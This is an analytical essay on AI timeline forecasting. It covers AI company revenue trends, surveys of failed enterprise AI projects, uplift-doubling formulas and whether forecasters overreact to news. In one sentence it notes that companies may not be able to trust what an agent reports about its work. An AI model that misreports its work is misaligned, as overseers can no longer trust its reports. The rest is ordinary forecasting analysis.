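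The two companies' combined growth has also slowed, so lost share does not explain everything. You and Bye put their total at $105 billion in August, after it had grown at an annual rate of 7.5 times since January. By the end of October it was about $131 billion. If the August total mostly reflects the end of July, that is an annual rate of about 2.4 times, slower than in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and more than doubled in the second, but grew only 47% in the third. Anthropic warns in its filing for investors that growth in its annualised revenue will slow, possibly sharply.

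A slowdown across the industry is better evidence for longer timelines than flat sales at OpenAI, but it is still weak. Spurts of adoption end whether models are improving quickly or slowly, and three months of figures built on 28-day windows are noisy. The slowdown also coincided with the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. In a forecast of an AC, direct measurements of ability should count for more than sales.

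Slower revenue growth has already caused one false alarm. Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's growth had slowed from 10x a year to 7x a year since July 2025, and suggested that a slowdown might have begun. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

Industry totals need even more care. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion a year for all generative AI in June 2026, after removing double counting. But *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025 that range from $37 billion to almost $1.5 trillion, because one covers American companies' spending on generative AI and another covers all AI spending worldwide. Anyone who compares this year's total from one source with last year's from another could mistake a difference in coverage for a boom or a collapse.

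### How revenue forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected too little revenue. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd notes that the total had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

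Forecasts can also be too high. Todd's median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which he concedes may prove too high. If he meant OpenAI and Anthropic, their total would have to rise by about 70% in the last two months to reach it. His range was wide enough to include a lower figure.

These results show why a forecaster should distinguish the level of revenue from its growth. The two companies' revenue, at about $131 billion, is well above what the superforecasters expected and more than twice the $60 billion that Cotra gave in January as her slow-side figure for three companies. This year's total is therefore no reason for someone who relied on either forecast to lengthen a timeline, though it is a reason for someone who assumed revenue would keep growing 7.5 times a year.

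### Turning revenue into a date

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast an AC. It compares the annualised revenue of the leading AI company with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The forecasters then guess what the leading company's revenue would be when it first had an AC, and read off the date when the curve reaches that figure. Because the model ties revenue to AI ability rather than to dates, it can account for slower data centre construction or for AI that speeds up research.

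The group's figures show the index rising about 15 points a year, which would mean revenue growing tenfold every year. The forecasters expected this to slow soon and assumed a current growth rate of 5 to 7 times a year. They did not name a shortfall that would lengthen their forecast, but their assumption implies one. Growth at that rate would have taken Anthropic from $65 billion at the end of July to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion.

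The table shows how much such a shortfall could matter if it lasted. It assumes that the leading company has an AC once its revenue reaches $650 billion, which is an invented figure.

| Annual growth in the leading company's revenue | Revenue at the end of July 2027 | When revenue reaches $650 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times, the past pace | $650 billion | July 2027 |
| 6 times, within the group's assumed range | $390 billion | November 2027 |
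| 3 times | $195 billion | Late summer 2028 |
| 2.4 times, Anthropic's pace from July to October | $156 billion | Early 2029 |

If revenue multiplies by 2.4 each year instead of by 6, it takes roughly twice as long to reach any target. If Anthropic's annualised revenue is below $200 billion next July and no rival has overtaken it, the revenue method should give a date most of a year later than the group's assumption did, or later still. The overall forecast would move less, because the forecasters also use time horizons and coding uplift, and they give uplift the most weight.

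The reason for the shortfall matters too. The later date is right if the index stops rising, but if it keeps rising while price competition holds revenue down, the forecasters should instead lower the revenue they associate with an AC, since a company could have one while earning much less than they guessed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made this objection, and another pointed out that adoption and generous financing can increase sales without any gain in ability. The group acknowledges that profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers also affect revenue.

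Changes in market share also distort the method. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025 while combined revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI grew less than fivefold, so part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with a larger rival. Growth from catching up ends once a company leads the market. Using the main developers' combined revenue would remove most of this effect.

In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier, although Anthropic's revenue was already below the path they had assumed in August. The change was reasonable for milestones in AI research, which METR had studied directly. Revenue is more relevant to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which has to be useful in almost every kind of office job.

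Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* uses this kind of evidence. It finds that trends in AI's economic impact point to the full automation of remote work in about a decade, but predicts that those trends will slow. AI revenue is now about a thousandth of the world economy. You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that it would take about six years to match the size of today's economy if it tripled every year, ten years if it doubled, and 17 if it grew by 50%. Several years of growth near 50% would be good evidence for longer timelines.

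### The claim that 95% of organisations saw no return

Reports of failed AI projects usually rely on surveys. The most repeated figure dates from the summer of 2025, when Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. They worked for NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops technology for networks of AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

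The 95% figure comes from tools built or bought for a particular business task. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% without a return therefore includes organisations that had never run a pilot, and one in four of those that had run one succeeded.

The definition of success was also demanding and relied on reports from users and executives. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, and nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying one. Challapally and colleagues treated these chatbots mainly as an aid to individual workers, whose saved time seldom showed up in company accounts. People at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, often without official approval, and any benefit was unlikely to count as a return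 on a company project.

The sample was small and not random. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them, and the true share could easily be three times as high. The report calls its figures only directionally accurate. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, because the report recommends agents that remember and learn, the kind of system the project aims to connect.

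That recommendation nevertheless rests on the finding most relevant to timelines, which is that users complained the tools did not retain feedback or adapt to how their organisation worked. A model that needs the same correction every week lacks an ability that most jobs require, and better management cannot fully make up for that lack.

### Abandoned pilots and cancelled agents

In 2025, the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed a much larger sample of more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe. Of these, 42% said their company had abandoned most of its AI initiatives before they reached production, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company scrapped 46% of its trial projects. Respondents most often named cost, data privacy and security as obstacles.

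The rise from 17% to 42% could occur even if companies were using AI more, because companies also abandon more projects when they try more of them. Suppose a company tries four projects one year and keeps three, then tries 20 the next year and keeps eight. It abandoned most of its projects in the second year, yet added more than twice as many working ones as in the first. The survey would need to count surviving projects to show whether companies were using AI less.

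Gartner, another research firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. It said that many vendors were relabelling older chatbots and automation software as agents, and that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. In the same announcement, it predicted that agents would make at least 15% of everyday work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024, so it did not regard the cancellations as a sign that the technology had stalled.

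The prediction's deadline is still a year away, and the result will be hard to check because nobody keeps a full list of agent projects. Companies also cancel many ordinary software projects, so a 40% cancellation rate would be unsurprising whether AI progress is fast or slow.

Spending in 2026 does not fit the idea that almost all customers get nothing from AI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and the number of customers paying it at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900. Some of that money may pay for pilots that will fail, so the share of large customers who renew would be a better test. Individual use has also exceeded expectations. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

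Company-wide benefits are harder to find. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, coding agents raised the amount of code much more than the number of finished projects. Such a firm could truthfully report no return in a survey, even though the agents had done what it asked.

### Which failures should move a timeline

A failed project is evidence about AI only to the extent that the model caused the failure. Project managers may not know the cause, and they may find it easier to blame the technology than to admit that nobody had decided what to use it for.

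| Cause of failure | How to recognise it | What it should do to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the work | It fails at well-run companies too, and newer models do no better | Move the milestone that needs this ability later |
| The model does not learn on the job | People keep making the same corrections | Move TED-AI later, and an AC by less |
| Poor data or no access to the right systems | The same model succeeds where records are in order | Very little |
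| Poor management | Nobody set a goal or measured results before the project began | Nothing |
| Slow integration or review | Good work waits for people to approve it | Very little, unless AI companies have the same problem |
| High running costs | The model succeeds, but a person is cheaper | Move widespread use later, and ability by less |

The working test for TED-AI allows three months of well-funded preparation, which helps with borderline cases. If a project failed because customer records were in five incompatible databases, that is no evidence against TED-AI, because engineers could probably fix the problem in that time. If an agent had all the records and still could not work out which customers to call, that would be some evidence against TED-AI. Bad data and poor management can still delay later models by reducing revenue, but only if they hold back sales across the industry long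 enough to change what investors will fund.

Headline failure rates greatly overstate the evidence for longer timelines, because many projects fail for reasons other than the limits of AI. If companies cancel 40% of agent projects, and a quarter of those (an invented share) failed because of the model, then only 10% of all projects failed because of what AI could not do. Many of those will have used models that are now out of date. Companies could rerun them with current models, using the original data and the original standard of success. If most projects that failed in 2025 because of the model still failed for the same reason in late 2027, that would be a good reason to expect TED-AI later.

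## Turning several signs of slowdown into a later date

A real slowdown would probably produce several kinds of bad news at once, and a single decision could cause all of them. If a large AI company cut its spending on chips, it would have less computing power a year later. Its next model might then be late, and benchmark scores would stay flat because there was no new model to test.

### Counting a shared cause once

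Suppose a forecaster thinks that a spending cut, a late model and a flat benchmark are each 40% likely if progress is slow and 20% likely if it is fast. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, but that is correct only if none of the signs makes the others more likely.

After a spending cut, the next model will probably be late whether progress is slow or fast. Say the chances are 80% and 70%. After a cut and a late model, say flat scores are 90% and 80% likely. The combined ratio is then:

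2 × (80/70) × (90/80) ≈ 2.6

The second and third stories add little evidence because the first made them likely. The forecaster should estimate how likely each new item is given everything already known, once assuming slow progress and once assuming fast progress.

A direct measurement should also replace an earlier, indirect sign. Once the forecaster knows how many chips a company received this year, the company's old spending guidance adds almost no information about this year's computing power.

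Slower growth in computing power could itself slow progress in algorithms, if researchers need large experiments to find better ones. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), cites one analysis in which the most important recent algorithms bring little benefit until models are large, and another in which limits on computing power barely slow the search for better algorithms. If the first analysis is right, the slowdowns in computing power and algorithms are largely the same slowdown.

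Forecasters' opinions can also share a source. Mowshowitz collects timelines revised after METR's assessment of Anthropic, including those of the AI Futures Project, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their reasoning may add something, but a reader who has already updated on METR's assessment should not count each revision as new evidence.

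The same problem affects forecasting methods. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when he found that three ways of forecasting an Automated Coder (AC), based on time horizon, revenue and coding uplift, "independently" gave almost the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and all three used the same model of how AI improves. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. If the shared model assumed slower growth in computing power, all three dates would move later, but that would count as one reason for a longer timeline rather than three.

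### Early signs and direct signs

The earliest signs of a slowdown tend to be the least direct.

| Sign | When it would appear | How directly it bears on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lower spending guidance | About a year before weaker models | Indirectly, since plans and accounting change |
| Slower growth in installed chips | Some months before weaker models | Fairly indirectly, since better algorithms can compensate |
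| A training run that falls short of its predicted loss | Before release, but only insiders see it | Directly, if engineers have ruled out faults |
| Late or weak releases | When ability slows, or during a deliberate delay | Moderately |
| Flat scores on benchmarks with room left | Soon after the releases | Directly, for the skills tested |
| Uplift among AI researchers stops growing | After they have used the new models for a while | Very directly, for an AC |
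| Slower revenue growth | Often months later | Indirectly, though it can cause the next spending cut |

An early sign justifies a small, provisional change to the forecast. If spending guidance falls but uplift is still growing a year later, the forecaster should reverse most of that change. A sign deserves more weight if its cause is separate from those of the other signs. If models got no better at choosing research directions while computing power kept growing, a spending cut could not explain the failure, and the forecaster could treat it as mostly new evidence.

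### From a smaller uplift to a later date

The simplest model in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* turns changes like these into dates. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate until coding is fully automated. An uplift of 2x becomes 3x after one doubling, 5x after two and 9x after three. The waiting time is:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

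Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an AC at an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Inputs in August 2026 | Months to AC | Date | What would support these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x, doubling every 5 months | 21 | May 2028 | Kokotajlo's evidence at the time |
| 2x, every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 | Repeated trials of the same design show slower growth |
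| 1.04x, every 5 months | 44 | April 2030 | A trial without selection problems finds almost no gain |
| 4x, every 5 months | 13 | September 2027 | A good trial confirms what Anthropic's staff reported |
| 2x, every 5 months, AC at 32x | 25 | September 2028 | Companies still need their engineers at 20x |

Doubling the doubling time always doubles the wait. Halving the amount by which today's uplift exceeds one adds only one doubling time, so a mistake about today's uplift matters less unless it is very large. The uplift needed for an AC matters least, since using the 32x from the group's full model adds less than four months.

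The 1.04x row is more pessimistic than it looks. Kokotajlo used 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because it was the lower estimate from METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. If uplift was 1.04x in October 2025, two doublings of the 4% gain would have raised it to 1.16x by August 2026, and the wait would be 34 months instead of 44.

The doubling time matters most, but the evidence for it is poor. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in one survey and 4x about seven months later. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. The group raised this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys also differ, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's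 coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

The group argues that exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. This is true if staff exaggerate uplift minus one by a constant factor. If staff instead overstated their total speed by 20% in both surveys, the corrected figures would be about 1.04x and 3.3x, and uplift minus one would have doubled every 1.2 months. When uplift in the first survey is close to 1x, a small error in that survey greatly changes the estimated growth.

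A later measurement would help more. Starting from 2x in August 2026, uplift should reach 5x by June 2027 if the doubling time is 5 months, but only 3x if it is 10 months. A trial would have to be precise enough to distinguish 3x from 5x.

### Why the doubling might not stay steady

The AI Futures Project expects training compute and staff to grow more slowly, which could lengthen the doubling time. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also thinks AI's judgment and alignment could limit coding uplift. If companies cannot trust what an agent reports about its work, improvements in its technical skill will save them less time.

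The doubling time could also shorten. In the group's full model, it falls as AI takes over more coding tasks and speeds up the research that produces better AI. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolated researchers' self-reported uplift in November, they got a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in mid-2028 by assuming steady exponential growth, and in the second half of 2027 with most of their other simple methods. They think the steady growth assumption is probably too cautious, but that the self-reports may be too high.

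They also filtered their full model, keeping only simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November. In those simulations, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth than was typical of the first group. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how large the speed-up is and how quickly it grew.

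The required level is also uncertain in both directions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that managers might start giving work to AI instead of employees well before uplift reaches 32x, or only after the best programmers' uplift has gone far beyond that.

A slowdown delays the date more than an equal percentage speedup brings it forward. In the 21-month example, if each doubling after the first takes 30% longer than the one before, the wait grows to about 34 months, an increase of 13. If each takes 30% less time, the wait shrinks to 13 months, a decrease of only eight.

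By November, the group expected a SAR, a harder milestone than an AC, in 2027. The August dates are therefore useful mainly for showing how the inputs affect the result, and a forecaster using the formula today should replace the inputs first.

### What "progress slows" would look like

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, includes a scenario called "progress slows", in which AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants. They have wide knowledge, reason well about structured problems, use computers and the web on a person's behalf, and correct some of their mistakes during longer tasks. However, they cannot reliably learn new skills, and they handle physical tasks only in controlled places such as factories. They would therefore fall well short of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

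The scenario compares AI progress to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, then fewer once they had found the easy ones. In the scenario, AI progress begins to slow when training for reasoning works less well outside fields such as mathematics and coding, and developers fail to build systems that can learn on the job. Investors see lower returns, and shortages of energy, data and hardware also limit growth.

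The first sign to look for is therefore little progress, across successive models, at learning on the job or at work whose results are hard to check. If the slowdown comes mainly through investment, weak revenue growth should come next, followed by lower spending guidance and slower growth in computing power. Flat scores across many benchmarks would come later. This order is not fixed, because an electricity shortage could start the slowdown without weak revenue.

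Spending has not followed this path. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026. Four companies alone are now on course to invest up to about $1.15 trillion. Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic has slowed, but this has not yet reduced overall spending.

AI has already reached some of the abilities that the scenario expects for 2030. The scenario's numbers come from a paper by Hobbs and colleagues, who started from GPT-5's time horizon and assumed that each doubling would take 30% longer than the last. This gives a time horizon of about two days for software tasks by mid-2030, which means about 48 hours of human work because they use 24-hour days. Faisal reports that the best models can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the measurements are comparable, software ability has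 nearly reached the scenario's 2030 level more than three years early.

The scenario could still describe slower-moving fields, and someone who expects slow progress towards TED-AI can point to them. The scenario's figures for mid-2030 include one-hour web-navigation tasks, up from 2.5 minutes in 2025, and ten hours of driving without human help, up from about an hour and a half.

A forecaster who borrows the scenario has to choose between keeping its abilities and keeping its rate of slowing. If horizons start at 40 hours in November 2026, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 30% longer than the last, the horizon would be about a working year by mid-2030, far beyond the scenario's original figure. After one year, it would have grown sixfold, compared with tenfold if every doubling took 3.6 months. METR's margins of error could hide that difference. After two years,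 the gap would be much clearer, at about 18-fold compared with 100-fold.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK government, describes its slow path as one in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. That definition is harder to measure, but rapid progress in software alone does not rule out the slow path.

### A later median with a large early chance

The earlier examples can be combined to show how several signs of slowdown change a whole forecast. Let "fast" mean that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and "slow" mean that it doubles every 10. The forecaster gives the slow case a 30% chance before seeing the spending cut, late model and flat benchmark. A combined likelihood ratio of 2.6 raises this to 52%, while the mistaken ratio of 8 raises it to 77%. The chances in the second and third columns are invented, and allow for uncertainty about the other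 inputs.

| AC by the end of | If fast | If slow | Before the news | After, counting the cause once | After, multiplying all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 2% | 25% | 18% | 9% |
| 2028 | 80% | 12% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 2029 | 95% | 45% | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| 2030 | 99% | 70% | 90% | 84% | 77% |

The median moves from about September 2028 to March 2029. Multiplying all three ratios would put it in October 2029, a delay more than twice as long. Even after the correct update, there is a 44% chance of an AC by the end of 2028, and someone who plans only for the new median would be unprepared for that.

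Later arrival dates also tend to be more spread out. In the AI Futures Project's model, computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, so a milestone that AI doesn't reach during the present boom may take much longer to reach.

Some evidence should widen a forecast without moving its median. If the forecaster learns that the uplift surveys and trials are both unreliable, uplifts of 4x and 1.04x both become more credible. With a 5-month doubling time, an uplift of 4x implies an AC in September 2027, and 1.04x implies one in April 2030. The median might stay at May 2028, but the chances of an AC before 2028 and after 2029 should both rise.

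Halstead made a different adjustment in August. His model gave about a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of an AC after January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%. This kind of adjustment is appropriate when the concern is unknown obstacles, which can delay an AC by many years but seldom bring it forward.

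A single later date is least useful when the evidence supports two very different futures. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which Tadepalli considers unlikely. Suppose a reader thinks TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving only after 2036. Any year from 2029 to 2036 could then be the median, although the reader does not expect TED-AI to arrive in any of those years.

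## Whether forecasters react evenly to fast and slow news

Forecasters have to estimate every likelihood ratio by judgment. Those who give too much weight to news of fast progress and too little to news of slow progress will end up with timelines that are too short, even if their arithmetic is careful. Critics said this was happening in November 2026, when many people moved their dates much earlier within a few weeks. People who doubt that AI will advance quickly can make the opposite mistake.

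### What a forecaster can expect to learn

Probability theory requires a forecaster's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is. If the two differ, the forecaster already knows something they have not used, and they should change their forecast now.

The rule covers the average change, and the direction can still be predictable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly gain one percentage point of confidence, but they have a 1% chance of losing 99 points, so the average change is zero.

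Timelines can work the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder (AC) by the end of 2029. They think next quarter's news has an 80% chance of being fast, which would raise their figure to 65%, and a 20% chance of being slow, which would lower it to 40%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 60%. If every quarter is like this one, there is a 41% chance that the forecaster's timeline moves earlier four times in a row, so a run of moves in one direction doesn't prove bias.

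It is also unclear which way a biased forecaster would lean, because people differ on which news is bad. If forecasters tend to play down bad news, those who fear early AI would discount evidence of fast progress, while investors in data centres or patients hoping for new medicines would discount evidence of a slowdown.

### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, two economists, turn the rule about averages into a test of whether people change their minds too much. For a probability p that changes over time, they compare two quantities:

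movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start, minus p(1 − p) at the end

The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. To see why, call the next probability q. Because q averages to p, the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p², and so does the average fall from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q).

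Suppose a forecaster's probability of an AC by the end of 2029 goes from 50% to 30%, 45%, 40% and then 65%.

| Change | Squared change |
|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.0400 |
| 30% to 45% | 0.0225 |
| 45% to 40% | 0.0025 |
| 40% to 65% | 0.0625 |
| Total movement | 0.1275 |

Uncertainty fell by only 0.0225, from 0.25 to 0.2275. The forecaster moved almost six times that much, which looks like overreaction to every headline.

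However, one series is not enough to judge a forecaster, because the two quantities are equal only on average. A forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty should have a total movement of 0.25 on average, and this forecaster's total so far is about half that. If an AC then arrives and the forecast jumps from 65% to 100%, the total will be exactly 0.25. If the deadline passes and the forecast drops from 65% to zero in one step, the total will be 0.55. Even 0.55 would be unremarkable. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a total of about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time, and they think the true threshold is nearer 1.31.

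The test would need about 24 series like the one above to reach a total movement of 3, the minimum Augenblick and Rabin suggest as a rule of thumb. The series should also be independent, but AI forecasts seldom are, because many of them respond to the same news.

The test does find overreaction in other fields. More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and on average their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that Americans' expectations about their own wages moved about five times as much as their uncertainty fell.

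The test is much worse at detecting a bias towards moving in one direction. For a single step from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). This is positive when someone above 50% moves down or someone below 50% moves up, so the test catches people who keep drifting back towards 50%. Someone who starts every forecast at 50% and always moves to 75% would pass, although no rational person could expect always to move up. To detect this bias, a critic would have to average the signed changes over many unrelated questions and check whether the result is close to zero.

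### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published the most complete history of changing AI forecasts, but the movement test cannot be applied to most of it, because the test requires probabilities for a fixed date and the history consists mainly of median dates. Medians are no easier to test than expected values, and Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person's expected value for a quantity can follow any path, because nobody can call a move too large without knowing how wide the range of possibilities is.

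The reasons for each change are more informative. In this table, AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| When | What moved | Direction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo's AGI median, from 2027 to 2028 | Later | An argument about the gaps between benchmark scores and real ability |
| July 2025 | Lifland's AGI median, from 2031 to 2033 | Later | Corrections to the group's model, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down |
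| August 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo's AGI median, from 2028 to December 2030 | Later | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's AC median, from late 2029 to mid 2028 | Earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower estimate of what an AC requires |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's AC median, from mid 2028 to November 2027 | Earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
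| November 2026 | All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027 | Earlier | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026. Comparing his January date of December 2030 with his August date of November 2027 would suggest a shift of three years, but the first is for TED-AI and the second is for an AC, which is much easier to reach. Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed no deliberate slowdown. That alone would move a forecaster's date earlier if they had previously allowed for one.

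Some of the remaining change came from revisions to the forecasting model. The July 2025 corrections would have been right regardless of what AI companies released that summer. The August 2026 update is harder to classify because the new methods in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also drew on recent evidence. The clearest change of mind about AI itself came in April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months after new AI models stayed on the fast trend.

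Lifland's longer record looks more one-sided. The AI Futures Project lists five moves in a row towards earlier dates, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He had started by deliberately discounting short timelines, reasoning that people who go into AI safety tend to already expect AI soon. He then found that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, which was a good reason to move. He attributes another of the five moves, in mid-2024, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which is a weaker reason unless those people knew something he did not. His updates in July and November 2025 moved his date later by a total of four years.

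The press covered the lengthening as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts the earlier forecast of 2027 for AI that codes by itself with a new one of the "early 2030s", and gives 2034 for superintelligence. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had mistaken the default output of its website, which then used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view.

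The article says that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and quotes Kokotajlo saying his timelines were already longer than that at publication. But it presents the change as a sign of growing doubt about AGI and does not mention the corrections to the model. A reader who lengthened a timeline because of the headline would have been reacting partly to a bug fix in the model.

### The charge of asymmetry

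In late November 2026, Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", citing people who had posted that METR's results made them feel physically ill. The charge holds only if the same people reacted less to similarly strong news of slow progress. Valentine had made a related charge the year before in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, expecting people to concede only slightly longer timelines.

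The slow news of 2025 did move forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of early automation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and readers of tdo's post counted GPT-5's time horizon as evidence against *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was about three and a half years later in January 2026 than at the start of 2025.

Forecasts moved more in November 2026, but the news was also more surprising. GPT-5 was slightly below trend, while the acceleration that METR reported was almost impossible under the model Lifland and colleagues used. An even-handed forecaster should update much more on the acceleration than on GPT-5. Feeling ill is also a poor guide to how much anyone updated, since people who fear early AI would feel worse about fast news however well they weighed it.

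Tadepalli's case is stronger on the evidence for slower progress from the same autumn, namely OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Google's return to the front. Both are weaker evidence than a direct measurement of progress, but each should still change a forecast at least slightly. A forecaster who shortened their timeline by a year because of METR's assessment should be able to say how much these two findings lengthened it.

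Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reacted more selectively. He updated strongly towards the early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after that point, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hinder it. He also argues that doubters who accept that progress has sped up, but deny that AI's labour is the cause, should conclude that a given amount of research effort produces more progress than they thought. This argument does not fully apply to Tadepalli, because the extra computing power for experiments that he suspects would speed up progress even if research effort brought no better returns than before.

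### Updates that were overdue

Mowshowitz instead attributes the sudden moves to many people correcting an earlier failure to update. He thinks they should have made much of the change months before, and asks what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal pace.

The rule about averages supports him if people expected the finding. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028, thinks METR has an 80% chance of finding a large acceleration, and knows that this finding would raise their forecast to 60%. Even if the opposite finding would lower it to zero, the average is 48%, so their forecast should be at least 48% before METR publishes.

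Carlsmith says people make this mistake when they expect better models in the abstract but are still shaken when they use one. In 2021, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of AI at 65%, which implied that he would put the danger at only about 8% if such AI existed. He soon realised he would be far more worried than that, and more than doubled his 5% estimate. He warns against staying close to an old number merely to look consistent.

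An overdue update and an overreaction look the same when they happen. Mowshowitz thinks both happened, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. An overdue update should last through 2027, while an overreaction should shrink even without new evidence of slow progress. The movement test is well suited to detecting this reversal if enough people record a probability for the same fixed date and keep revising it.

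Psychologists and economists have also found that people's reactions depend on how strong the evidence is. *Belief updating*, a page of course notes from the University of Bonn, cites work by Augenblick and colleagues (2023) on how the same person can overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If AI forecasters do this, they probably overreacted to GPT-5 and underreacted to METR's assessment, which is the opposite of what Tadepalli suspects.

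### Most forecasters had been too slow

If forecasters habitually overreact to fast news, they should predict faster progress than actually occurs. In October 2026, Todd scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that nearly all of them were too slow. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

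| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters on his panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
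| AI solves an open mathematics problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

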